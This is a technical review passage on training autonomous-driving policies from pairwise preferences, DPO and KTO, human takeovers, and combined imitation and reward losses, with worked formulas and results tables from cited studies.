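Changing a weight may also have little effect. Sisask found that drivers with very low penalties for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the penalty above a quarter of its maximum weight made no further difference. The collision weight had a clearer effect at the low end. Drivers in the lowest tenth of its range were involved in 49% of collisions, compared with the 19% expected if drivers were paired at random. Sisask set all the penalty weights to their maximum for the benchmark tests, while Jaeger and colleagues point out that GigaFlow's weights must be tuned after training to get a good driver.

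## Pairwise preferences between trajectories

Writing a reward requires deciding how much each quality of a drive matters. To give a pairwise preference, a rater only has to look at two trajectories for the same scene and pick the better one. This suits the many scenes in which several trajectories are feasible and, as Yang and colleagues observe in their survey, the question is which one is more appropriate.

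Comparing two drives is easier than scoring one because it doesn't need a scale. A rater who gives a lane change 7 out of 10 has to apply the same standard in the next scene, and other raters have to share it. In a comparison, both trajectories share the same road and traffic, so the rater only has to judge which is better. Huang, Weng and colleagues (2024) use comparisons in *Gen-Drive*, arguing that even people find it hard to give a scene an accurate reward value.

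Comparing trajectories is also easier for people than demonstrating them. A passenger who could not drive a difficult merge well can still tell which of two merges felt better. The passenger does not have to name a preferred driving style in advance, which participants in Basu and colleagues' study could not do reliably.

### From choices to rewards

People do not choose consistently, especially between similar trajectories. Most methods allow for this with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each trajectory has a hidden reward r and that the better one usually wins:

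P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose trajectory A brakes early and has a reward of 2, while B brakes late and has a reward of 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that people choose A 73% of the time. Equal rewards would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give 95%.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two trajectories' rewards, so adding 10 to both changes no prediction. Comparisons within a scene therefore leave an additive constant for that scene undetermined. This is harmless when a policy chooses among trajectories for one scene, but it is a problem when adding up rewards over a long drive, because the constants are arbitrary.

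A single comparison shows which trajectory someone prefers, but not by how much. The model estimates the size of the preference from how often people disagree, which fails where they all agree. If 90% of people prefer a smooth stop to a harsh one, the implied reward difference is 2.2. If all 1,000 people asked prefer the harsh stop to a collision, this is good evidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would choose the collision, but that only requires a difference of 5.8. The answers are therefore consistent with the step from a harsh stop to a collision being less than three times as large as the step from a smooth stop to a harsh one. In the earlier example of hard braking, even a ratio of 10,000 allowed a policy to accept extra crashes for a smoother ride.

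Comparisons can therefore help set the balance between comfort and progress, where people's choices vary, but not the penalty for a crash. A developer could ask people to compare risks, but a drawing of a five-second trajectory does not show a one-in-a-million chance of a collision.

### Fitting a reward model

The older route from comparisons to a policy has two stages. A developer first trains a reward model, a network that takes a scene x and a trajectory y and outputs a score. For each pair with winner y_w and loser y_l, the loss is

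−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is 1.31 if the network scores the winner one point below the loser, and 0.31 if it scores the winner one point above.

Reinforcement learning then trains the policy π to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring outputs.

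Gen-Drive takes this approach, with most comparisons made by software. Its policy is a diffusion model that generates five-second trajectories for the car and nearby road users. For each of 5,000 scenes, the model produced 32 varied plans, and Huang and colleagues drew 50 pairs from them. A program first checked each pair for collisions and departures from the road. If that did not settle which plan was better, the vision-language model GPT-4o chose between them using a front-camera image, two overhead drawings and the planned positions. This produced 250,000 comparisons, which would take a person almost 700 hours at ten seconds each.

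Huang and colleagues used the reward model both to pick the best of 16 generated plans and to fine-tune the generator. They tested the results on nuPlan, with other traffic moving as recorded:

| How Gen-Drive obtains its plan | nuPlan score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| One plan, no fine-tuning | 82.6 |
| Best of 16 according to PDMS | 80.9 |
| Best of 16 according to the reward model | 85.1 |
| One plan, after fine-tuning on PDMS | 85.5 |
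| One plan, after fine-tuning on the reward model | 86.3 |
| Best of 16 according to the reward model, after fine-tuning on it | 87.5 |

The reward model did better than PDMS in both roles, though by only 0.8 points in fine-tuning. A rule-based planner scored 91.2, but Huang and colleagues point out that its designers optimised it for nuPlan's measures.

The best result also depends on when training stopped. With 16 plans to choose from, the score was 84.4 after 500 steps of fine-tuning, 87.5 after 1,000, 84.6 after 1,500 and 81.2 after 2,000. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy eventually exploits errors in the reward model. The score without fine-tuning was 85.1, so only stopping at 1,000 steps improved it, and they chose that stopping point using the same benchmark on which they report their results.

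They describe GPT-4o's judgements as reasonable but give no rate of agreement with people. In the example they print, GPT-4o chose the plan with more changes of speed and direction because it seemed more responsive to traffic. A passenger might find the same plan restless, since passengers feel braking that neither a model nor a person can feel from drawings and lists of positions.

### Direct preference optimization

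Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues developed it for language models, but the derivation applies to any policy that gives each trajectory a probability. It starts from the same objective, average reward minus the KL penalty. The policy that maximises this objective is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

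The best policy thus takes the reference policy's probabilities and raises those of high-reward trajectories. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is expensive to compute because it sums over every possible trajectory. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards in the same scene, so the term with Z(x) cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the two policies can supply. The loss for a pair is

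−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

Minimising it makes the winner more likely relative to the loser than it was under the reference policy.

The parameter β, sometimes called the temperature, determines how strongly differences in reward affect the policy's choices. Suppose A and B are equally likely under the reference policy and A's reward is higher by 1. When β is 1, the best policy chooses A 2.7 times as often as B, or 73% of the time, which matches the share of people who prefer A. When β is 0.1, it chooses A about 22,000 times as often as B.

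This restraint weakens when no pair has conflicting labels, as when each pair is labeled only once. The loss then keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser widens, whatever the value of β, so developers stop training early or add an imitation loss. The loss can also fall while both trajectories become less likely, provided the loser's probability falls faster. Some of the lost probability can go to trajectories that nobody compared.

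Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO weights each pair's training step by how wrongly the policy currently orders that pair. The weight is 0.95 if the policy's implied reward favours the loser by 3, but 0.05 if it favours the winner by 3. In their tests, training without this weighting could make a language model degenerate.

The same formula shows why some pairs have little effect on how the car drives. Training raises the log probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, so if the two trajectories are almost identical, the changes nearly cancel. A pair can also be too easy, with a loser that the policy would almost never produce. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every pair has a weight of 0.5, even one in which the losing trajectory hits a wall. If the policy already gave that trajectory a probability of one in a million, making it rarer hardly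 changes the driving.

DPO suits policies that build a trajectory from discrete tokens or choose one from a fixed set, as in Shang and colleagues' DriveDPO, because these policies output explicit probabilities. DPO is harder to apply to diffusion models because they do not output such probabilities.

### VL-DPO and model-made comparisons

*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) applied DPO to a token-based policy from Waymo. For each scene, the policy proposed 12 trajectories covering five seconds. The vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro received camera images from the previous four seconds, an overhead drawing of each trajectory, the car's speed and the route. It was instructed to describe the scene, identify hazards and recommend a manoeuvre before choosing a trajectory. Pairing its choice with each of the other 11 gave about 22,400 pairs from 2,037 scenes.

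The test used 479 other scenes, each with three trajectories that people had scored from 0 to 10. A policy's rater score depends on which of these its trajectory matches, and its displacement error is the distance between its trajectory and the highest-scored one.

| Training after the initial imitation stage | Rater score | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| DPO on Gemini's pairs | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
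| Imitation of the top-rated trajectory | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation, plus DPO on human pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation, plus DPO on Gemini's pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

DPO on Gemini's pairs alone raised the rater score slightly but moved the policy further from the trajectory people liked best, possibly because the loss controls only the relative probabilities of the trajectories in each pair. Imitating the top-rated trajectory worked much better, and combining the two worked best. Xu and colleagues conclude that DPO is a useful addition to imitation but does not replace it. The best policy still depends on human ratings for its imitation stage.

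The comparison with human pairs does not show that Gemini judges driving better than people do. The human ratings provided only three pairs per scene, while Gemini provided 11, made up of trajectories that the policy itself had proposed. Xu and colleagues suggest that having more pairs helped. Human pairs also gave the lower displacement error.

The trajectories Gemini chose had an average rater score of 7.30, only slightly higher than the 7.23 for the policy's most likely trajectory. Xu and colleagues attribute the small difference partly to the measure, because once a plan is close enough to match a human-rated trajectory, getting closer doesn't raise its score. The displacement error did fall, from 3.19 to 2.95 metres.

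### Human raters and driving styles

Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a policy called TrajHF to drive more aggressively. They first tried to label driving styles by hand, but this was too slow, so they used moments when drivers had taken over from the automated system to find situations where style matters, such as overtaking through the opposite lane. They collected 4,489 clips this way and used 3,835 of them for training. The original policy had learned from nearly 488,000 clips of ordinary driving.

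Despite its title, TrajHF uses selected demonstrations as its human feedback and does not fit a reward model to comparisons. Its reward is the negative distance between a planned trajectory and the one an aggressive human drove, both averaged over the plan and measured at its end. Reinforcement learning with GRPO maximises this reward, while an imitation loss keeps the policy close to its earlier behaviour.

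Li and colleagues use comparisons only to test the result, because distance from the human path is a poor measure of style. If the human overtakes a cyclist, a plan that also overtakes but goes a little faster can be further from that path than its style would suggest. For 199 clips, five professional annotators looked at pairs of trajectories without knowing which policy had produced which, and either chose the one that better fitted the aggressive style or called a tie.

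Annotators judged the policy trained with reinforcement learning better than or equal to the original in 75% of cases, and one trained by ordinary imitation on the same clips in 65%. These figures count ties as successes, so a policy identical to the original would score 100%. But annotators preferred the original in only 25% of cases after reinforcement learning, compared with 35% after imitation. They were judging how well each trajectory fitted a style, not which car they would prefer to ride in.

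Reinforcement learning also made the policy's plans more alike. On the aggressive test clips, the average error of its plans fell from 1.49 to 1.12 metres, but the error of the best plan in each group rose from 0.77 to 0.88 metres. TrajHF's often-quoted PDMS of 94.0 comes from a separate test of the trajectory generator, with 100 candidate plans filtered per scene, and is weak evidence about the style training.

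Li and colleagues average the five annotators' judgements to reduce individual bias, and acknowledge that human labels can be subjective and inconsistent. Averaging works well for errors caused by inattention but not for real differences in taste. Suppose 60% of raters always want the car to overtake a cyclist promptly, and 40% always want it to wait. The Bradley–Terry model represents this as a mild preference that no individual rater holds, with a reward difference of 0.41. If the reference policy finds both options equally likely and β is 0.1, the best policy overtakes 98% of the time. With β at 1, it overtakes 60% of the time, so each passenger sometimes gets a style they dislike.

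Test sets can hide such disagreement. *DriveJudge* (2026), for example, evaluates its method on 862 pairs from the DriveCritic collection after removing the ambiguous ones. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tries to avoid asking for judgements by assuming that a passenger prefers whichever trip has the higher average emotion score, and tests the approach on simulated passengers. Averaging over a trip would give little weight to a brief fright, such as one from late braking, even if that was what the passenger remembered.

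### Comparisons from rule scores

A program can also compare trajectories by calculating a benchmark score for each. This takes little effort and gives consistent results, but anything the score omits is also missing from the comparisons, as it would be from a reward based on the score.

An overall score also doesn't show why a trajectory lost. In *Autoregressive End-to-End Planning with Time-Invariant Spatial Alignment and Multi-Objective Policy Refinement*, Zhao, Ban and colleagues (2025) try to isolate the reasons. For each scene, their policy generates 128 candidate trajectories, and the five with the best overall scores become winners. Their method then looks for four losers, each weak in one targeted quality: avoiding collisions, staying on the road, progress or time to collision. The time-to-collision loser, for example, stays on the road and hits nothing but passes too close to another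 vehicle. Comparing it with a winner should teach the policy specifically about safety margins.

The separation is imperfect because some failures occur together. A trajectory that collides also fails on time to collision and gets no credit for progress. The loss also averages the losers' log probability ratios before comparing them with the winners, so making one loser about 3,000 times less likely reduces the loss as much as making all four 7.4 times less likely. The policy can therefore improve on one fault and neglect the others.

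Post-training raised PDMS from 86.8 to 89.8, mostly through better road keeping and more progress. At the same stage of training, the policy trained on targeted pairs scored only about 0.2 points higher than the one trained on ordinary single pairs, so nearly all of the gain came from preference training in general. Zhao and colleagues also report that training was more stable with the targeted pairs. They did not target comfort because the policy's trajectories were already smooth enough to pass the comfort test.

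Pairing trajectories wastes data when a scene has several good ones but no suitable bad one to pair them with, or the reverse. EMPlan, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, labels trajectories individually. It keeps the quarter of the candidates closest to the human path and scores them with a reward built mainly from the components of PDMS. Those above one threshold count as good, those below another count as bad, and those in between serve as a reference group. Because the remaining candidates all resemble human driving, imitation might fail to reject the bad ones.

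The training method is Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, or KTO. For each trajectory, let q be the logarithm of its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, and let z be the average of q over the reference group. Apart from a weight for each label, the losses are

good trajectory: 1 − σ(β(q − z))

bad trajectory: 1 − σ(β(z − q))

With β at 1 and z at 0, a trajectory whose probability hasn't changed has a loss of 0.5. Doubling the probability of a good trajectory, or halving that of a bad one, reduces that trajectory's loss to 0.33. Both losses can be calculated without pairing good trajectories with bad ones.

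Fine-tuning raised EMPlan's PDMS from 88.3 to 89.6. It combined KTO with a second loss that trained the policy directly on the reward. Chen, Wang and colleagues did not test either loss alone or compare KTO with DPO, so it is unclear how much the unpaired labels contributed. Comparing EMPlan with Zhao and colleagues' policy, which scored 89.8, does not resolve this, because that policy has a different network and also uses LiDAR.

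Turning a score into labels discards its magnitude. In EMPlan, a trajectory just below the lower threshold gets the same label as one that causes a serious collision. Chen, Wang and colleagues argue that training on such labels is still useful, because a policy trained to predict exact scores can get the values roughly right but the ranking wrong. EMPlan and the policy from Zhao and colleagues both learned from parts of PDMS, and then their PDMS scores improved, so neither result is evidence about what people prefer.

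Unpaired labels also help when one of the two trajectories in a comparison was never driven in full. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses them for driving that led to a human takeover, because a pair would have to include the planned trajectory, which the car never finished.

### Choosing informative questions

When people answer the questions, each comparison takes time, so some earlier research focused on choosing good questions. These methods usually assume that the reward is a weighted sum of hand-written features, such as speed and distance from the lane centre. A program assigns probabilities to a range of possible weights and, after each answer, raises the probability of those that predicted it.

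A popular way to choose the next question, volume removal, looks for the one expected to rule out the most possible weights. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that it has an absurd best answer: showing the same trajectory twice. For two trajectories, the method maximises

1 − p² − (1 − p)²

where p is the program's estimate of the chance that the person picks the first one. This is largest when p is 0.5, and two identical trajectories guarantee a p of 0.5. The method had worked in practice only because its search usually stopped at some other question. Even then, the questions could be very hard. A program trying to find someone's preferred speed between 0 and 10 metres a second might ask them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

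Bıyık and colleagues replace this with information gain, which is the program's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's uncertainty when answering. For two identical trajectories, both uncertainties are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. If half the possible weights clearly favour A and the other half B, the program's uncertainty is 1 bit and the person's is close to zero, so the gain is almost 1 bit. The method therefore favours questions that the person can answer easily but whose answers the program can't predict. It can also offer "about equal" as an answer and stop when the next question isn't worth the effort. A later study with a driving task, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), found that information gain led to faster learning and fewer wrong answers, especially early on.

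Choosing questions by information gain can produce strange comparisons. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki et al., 2021) gives an example in which a car repeatedly crashes into another in one trajectory, and leaves the road and reverses in the other. The answer would reveal something about the weights for collisions and lane keeping, but little about how anyone wants to be driven. Katz and colleagues therefore compare only trajectories that are the best available under some plausible set of weights.

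Katz and colleagues also addressed a more basic limit: no number of answers can reveal a preference that the features cannot express. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions. With four hand-written features, for lane position, speed, heading and distance from the other car, the best trajectories for nearly all the drivers were almost identical. They then trained a small neural network on each driver's answers to provide a fifth feature. On 75 new comparisons, prediction accuracy improved by 2% to 21% for everyone except the driver whose choices the original features already predicted best. The resulting trajectories also varied more between drivers.

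The learned feature was also limited by its inputs. It received the distance to the other car but not which car was in front, so it gave the same value to being ahead and being behind. When Katz and colleagues added an input that distinguished the two, one driver's feature showed a preference for being ahead.

These methods collect preferences before the drive. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) presents a method that collects them during the drive, and only when an answer is likely to improve what the car does next. For example, if the car is stuck behind slower traffic and the passenger's preferred level of assertiveness is unknown, the program can prompt the passenger to choose between slowing down and moving right to overtake. If every plausible passenger would want the same action, the answer would not change what the car does next, so the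 program does not prompt for one.

Twenty-two people tried this method in a highway simulator. For those who cared most about speed, the car's average speed differed from their preference by 7.9% with this method, 14.7% when the program asked whenever it was uncertain, and 11.3% when it asked at random. The method asked about eight questions, slightly fewer than either alternative. It never repeated a question in consecutive steps, while the uncertainty method did so more than eight times on average. The method assumes that people answer immediately, which Myers and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic in city traffic. They suggest predicting useful questions several steps ahead so that people have time to respond.

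## Human takeovers as demonstrations and as preferences

Drivers who supervise an automated system give feedback without being asked, every time they take control. Their next actions are a demonstration of how to handle the situation. A takeover also resembles a pairwise preference, because the driver has rejected what the system was about to do in favor of something else.

A takeover can be more reliable as a preference than as a demonstration. According to *RLIF* (2023), which studies robots that learn from interventions, a person may correctly judge that a robot is acting badly without being able to do the task well. The record of the rejected behavior is also incomplete because the takeover interrupts it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that one can only estimate what the system would have done otherwise.

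### One takeover, second by second

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres a second towards a parked van and is not moving over. At time 0 the driver takes control and steers around the van. Four methods would each turn this event into different training data.

*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses only the two seconds after the takeover. It trains the policy to copy each corrective action and marks that action as better than the one the policy would choose at the same moment. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy to copy 2.5 seconds of corrective driving and also uses the last second before the takeover. Its method, TakeVLA, trains a vision-language-action model, which generates a written decision before it acts. Nobody recorded a better action for that last second, so the method corrects the written decision instead.

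In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) predict where the car would have been over the next 0.4 seconds if the driver had not taken over. They treat the driver's action as better than the policy's at those predicted positions, as well as at the car's actual position.

*Improving While Deployed* goes back furthest, marking as negative every path the car drove that starts in the six seconds before the takeover at time 0. Its policy plans six seconds ahead, so each of these paths includes the takeover. The method treats the system's earlier driving and the driver's own driving after time 0 as good examples.

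| Method | Before the takeover | After the takeover | Rejected alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| TakeAD | Unused | 2 s of actions to copy | The policy's most probable action |
| TakeVLA | 1 s of corrected written decisions | 2.5 s of actions to copy | None |
| Predictive Preference Learning | Unused | Actions to copy while the driver is in control | The policy's proposed action, now and at four predicted positions |
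| *Improving While Deployed* | 6 s of negative examples, with good examples before that | The driver's path to copy | The path the car actually took |

### Takeovers by a simulated expert

In both TakeAD and TakeVLA, the takeovers come from PDM-Lite rather than a human driver. PDM-Lite is a rule-based program with access to the exact position of everything in the CARLA simulator. In TakeAD, it takes control when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs from the policy's by more than a set amount.

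TakeAD alternates between imitation and preference training. In each round, the policy first imitates the original demonstrations and all the takeovers collected so far, as in DAgger. It then trains on that round's takeovers alone, using a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy. Apart from a constant, the loss for each pair is

−log σ(β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x) − γ)

Here y_w is the expert's action, y_l is the action to which the policy currently assigns the highest probability, and γ is a small margin. Once the expert's action becomes the most probable, y_w and y_l are the same and the pair no longer changes the policy. Because y_l changes during training, it is not always the action that led to the takeover.

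Liu and colleagues tested the policy on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 difficult routes in CARLA. Four rounds raised its driving score from 61.8 to 71.4 out of 100, after which the gains levelled off. The share of routes completed on time without a violation rose from 25% to 41%. In a separate comparison, this share was 29.8% with imitation alone, 33.2% with preference training alone and 34.9% with both. They explain that imitation makes the expert's action more likely but does not suppress the bad one, while preference training works poorly if the policy can't yet handle the situation at all.

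In that comparison, the two stages together added 4.0 points to the driving score. A hand-written rule had already added 5.5 points by pressing the throttle when the car had stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle ahead. The policy still scored far below PDM-Lite, the expert that corrected it, which scores 96.3.

TakeVLA tries to make the policy react before a takeover becomes necessary. For example, when PDM-Lite takes over to prevent a collision, the method changes the written decision from decelerating behind another car to stopping immediately. The model has learned to match its driving to its written decisions, so a more urgent decision should make it brake sooner. The method can name the right danger because the condition that triggered the takeover is known, whereas a log of human driving would not include it.

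Each of TakeVLA's three rounds produces about 40,000 samples from after takeovers and 10,000 from the one second before them. The method mixes these samples with the original demonstrations because training on takeover data alone gave the worst results of the mixtures tested. It then applies reinforcement learning in two-second reconstructions of the same scenes. The reward decreases by the car's distance from the expert's path, and by another 30 points for each step in which the car overlaps another road user.

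TakeVLA raised its starting policy's Bench2Drive score from 84.8 to 89.7, the share of routes completed without a violation from 65% to 74%, and average time to collision by 11.8%. When Gao and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time in the first round, correcting the written decisions before takeovers mainly increased the safety margin. It raised average time to collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds, but the driving score by only half a point.

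### Correcting a predicted path

Cai and colleagues tested their method with five students, who supervised an untrained policy in the MetaDrive driving simulator. The screen showed the policy's predicted path for the next second, and the students took over with a game controller if that path led to a crash.

Early takeovers keep the car safe, but they also keep it out of the dangerous positions that the policy most needs to learn to recover from. Copying the driver's correction to predicted positions provides some of the missing data. If the car is drifting towards a barrier and the driver steers left, the method assumes that steering left by the same amount would also be better than the policy's action at the positions predicted for 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 seconds later.

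This assumption becomes less accurate further into the future, because a car closer to the barrier may need sharper steering. Cai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the difference in expected reward between the human and the policy is at most of the order of

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

where ε measures how poorly the policy fits the preference pairs, δ_pref how far the copied corrections differ from what the human would really do, and δ_dist how far the positions in the pairs differ from those the policy visits. Predicting further ahead reduces δ_dist but increases δ_pref. Four steps worked best in MetaDrive.

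After 10,000 simulator steps, or about 12 minutes of supervision, the policy trained with Predictive Preference Learning completed 76% of its test drives. People had to control the car for 29% of its training steps. The best competing method completed 46% of its test drives and required human control for 49% of its training steps. Plain cloning of 20,000 steps of human driving completed none.

Further tests with a simulated expert show that the method needs to treat takeovers as both demonstrations and preferences. The full method completed 81% of drives. Without the preference pairs it completed 42%, and without the imitation loss only 4%. A version that copied the corrections at the predicted positions but didn't use the rejected actions completed 36%.

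These policies received numerical descriptions of their surroundings instead of camera images. Cai and colleagues also assume that the expert always knows the best correction and carries it out accurately, though they acknowledge that people may not.

### Imperfect takeovers on real roads

*Improving While Deployed* (November 2026) uses 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each log covers 30 seconds before the takeover and 30 seconds after.

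The six-second path that starts one second before a takeover contains one second of the system's driving and five seconds of the driver's correction, and the method labels the whole path negative. The reasoning is that even a necessary correction may have come too late, so a policy that copied the path would learn to react late.

The method trains a scorer to find a better path. For each negative example, part of its loss is

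log(1 + exp(s − s̄))

where s is the score of the path the car took and s̄ is a kind of average score for the alternatives. This loss is 0.69 when the two are equal and 0.05 when the recorded path scores 3 points lower. It therefore pushes down the recorded path without requiring anyone to decide which alternative is right. A second loss teaches the scorer to favour paths like those in the log, with only a tenth of the usual weight for negative examples.

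The alternatives include the policy's own plans, random variations on them, and the driver's correction moved 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. In the parked-van example, moving the correction two seconds earlier starts the swerve 20 metres sooner. On a bend, the same shift can take a car off the road, so the scorer needs the other alternatives too. The policy then learns to copy the best alternative if it scores clearly higher than the recorded path. This replaced about 34% of the recorded paths in the six seconds before takeovers.

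The team tested the policies in reconstructions of other takeovers, with the surrounding traffic moving as recorded:

| Training on takeover logs | Success when another car cuts in | Success in unprotected left turns | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 42.6% | 70.9% |
| Direct imitation | 84.9% | 63.8% | 75.3% |
| Full method | 92.7% | 72.3% | 81.6% |

Direct imitation helped overall but made the policy slightly worse when another car cut in. This is consistent with the policy learning to react late, although the difference is only about five scenes. The timing of the correction clearly mattered, since success rose from 75.9% to 81.5% when the method could move corrections by up to 2.5 seconds instead of 1.5.

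The team also trained a scorer on pairs inspired by TakeAD, treating the recorded path as the winner. Its success rate was 76.3%, compared with 81.4% for the full method in the same scenes and 77.2% for a scorer trained without a preference loss. Treating the correction as the winner makes sense when the expert is a program that reacts promptly, but with human drivers it can reward their delay in reacting as well as the correction.

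The success measure mainly covers collisions, so the results may not show how well the method fixes navigation problems, such as missing a turn. These problems were the most common cause of the original takeovers, accounting for 36% of them.

### Why drivers take over

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, provide further evidence that danger often peaks after a takeover. They collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with driver-assistance systems. In 2,031 of them, the car was following another vehicle and closing in on it when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The two seconds that TakeAD copies would therefore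 often include the smallest safety margin if the expert were human. We can't tell from this whether the drivers made matters worse, because nobody knows what the system would have done.

Many takeovers are not corrections. About 60% of those in Wang and Zhou's collection accompanied a turn, a lane change or a stop at a traffic light or sign. If the driver takes over to leave a motorway, the system may have been keeping its lane well, and marking the preceding seconds as negative would then penalise good driving.

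In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) asked drivers why they intervened. Seventeen Porsche employees commuted for a week with a system that controlled only the car's speed, and recorded a spoken explanation after each of their 3,335 interventions. Averaged across drivers, 53.7% of interventions reflected personal preference, 27.7% involved traffic situations the system was not designed to handle, 12.3% corrected wrong sensor or map information, and 2.3% were accidental.

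The most common intervention was a change of speed on a straight road. In 64% of these cases, the driver raised the set speed above the legal limit, so a policy trained on them would learn to speed. Preferences also varied widely. Six drivers accounted for more than 80% of the interventions to brake later for a lower speed limit, so training on everyone's data would apply their preference to the other drivers.

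The 103 Tesla users interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) gave still other reasons. Some expected the system to fail, while others were in a hurry, felt embarrassed in front of other road users, had an uneasy passenger or enjoyed driving. Vehicle logs do not record such motives, and even the visible circumstances can be ambiguous. When Wang and Zhou's team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the new labels matched the originals in only 79% of cases.

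A takeover also does not record how serious the problem was. A takeover to prevent a collision and one to go slightly faster can each produce one preference pair with the same weight. Hard braking is a clue, since Wang and Zhou found that drivers braked harder when they were closing in faster, but it would not show how serious a missed turn or a drift towards the kerb was.

### When nobody takes over

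Some methods also treat the absence of a takeover as feedback. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes one called Expert Intervention Learning, which assumes that the system's driving is good enough when nobody intervenes. It labels states as "bad" from shortly before a takeover until shortly before the person hands back control. *MILE* (2025) criticises earlier methods of this kind for not modelling why people choose not to intervene.

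It is often reasonable to assume that drivers who don't intervene are satisfied with what the system is doing. In the Porsche study, 13 of the 17 drivers were satisfied with the system's behaviour where they had not intervened, but three were neutral and one was dissatisfied. Schwager and colleagues had told the drivers to intervene whenever they felt the need, so the absence of an intervention was probably more informative than it would be on an ordinary trip.

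People may also overlook poor actions that cause no immediate trouble. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied eight people supervising simulated robot arms. The participants tended to step in after progress had stalled, and the quality of the robot's latest action only weakly predicted when they would. If drivers behave similarly, a car that follows too closely but keeps moving could go uncorrected for a long time.

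Finally, a driver may fail to take over because they aren't watching. Nordhoff and De Winter list failure to monitor the system among the reasons that Tesla's software switches itself off. Until the software switches off, a log without takeovers looks the same whether the driver is satisfied with the driving or looking at a phone.

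## Combining the signals in training

No single signal covers everything that matters in driving, so developers often train one policy on several. In their survey, Yang and colleagues write most post-training methods as the minimisation of one kind of sum:

average of L(π(o), signal) + λΩ

L measures how poorly the policy π fits a teacher, a preference or a reward in situation o. Ω is usually a penalty for moving away from an earlier policy, and λ sets its strength. The developer still has to decide which situations each signal should cover and what the policy should learn where the signals conflict.

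### Adding an imitation loss to a reward

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined two signals in the most direct way, by adding them up. Their method, BC-SAC, learned from more than 100,000 miles of Waymo driving in San Francisco. It maximises

E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ] + λ × E_D[log π(a|s)]

The first term is the expected return when the policy drives in simulation. The second is the average log probability that the policy gives to the human's action a in a recorded situation s, so raising it is a form of behaviour cloning.

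Where the recordings contain many similar situations, both terms shape the policy, but in unusual situations the reward has most of the influence. This allowed Lu and colleagues to use a simple reward, which is 0 as long as the car stays at least a metre from other vehicles and from the edge of the road. It falls by one point for each metre the car comes closer, and keeps falling for another metre after the car leaves the road. It has no terms for progress, comfort, lanes or traffic lights, because the policy was supposed to learn these from the recordings.

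They trained the policies below on the hardest tenth of the recorded scenes, as ranked by a classifier that predicts collisions and near misses. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road:

| Training | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Closed-loop imitation (MGAIL) | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
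| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

In the hardest scenes, BC-SAC failed less than half as often as plain cloning. Across all scenes, it failed slightly more often than MGAIL, which trains in simulation to visit the same states as human drivers. The reward therefore helped most where demonstrations were scarce.

BC-SAC also covered less distance. Hanging back makes it easy to stay a metre from everything, and the reward doesn't discourage it. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, the car went significantly further with little loss of safety, but large progress rewards made it perform worse.

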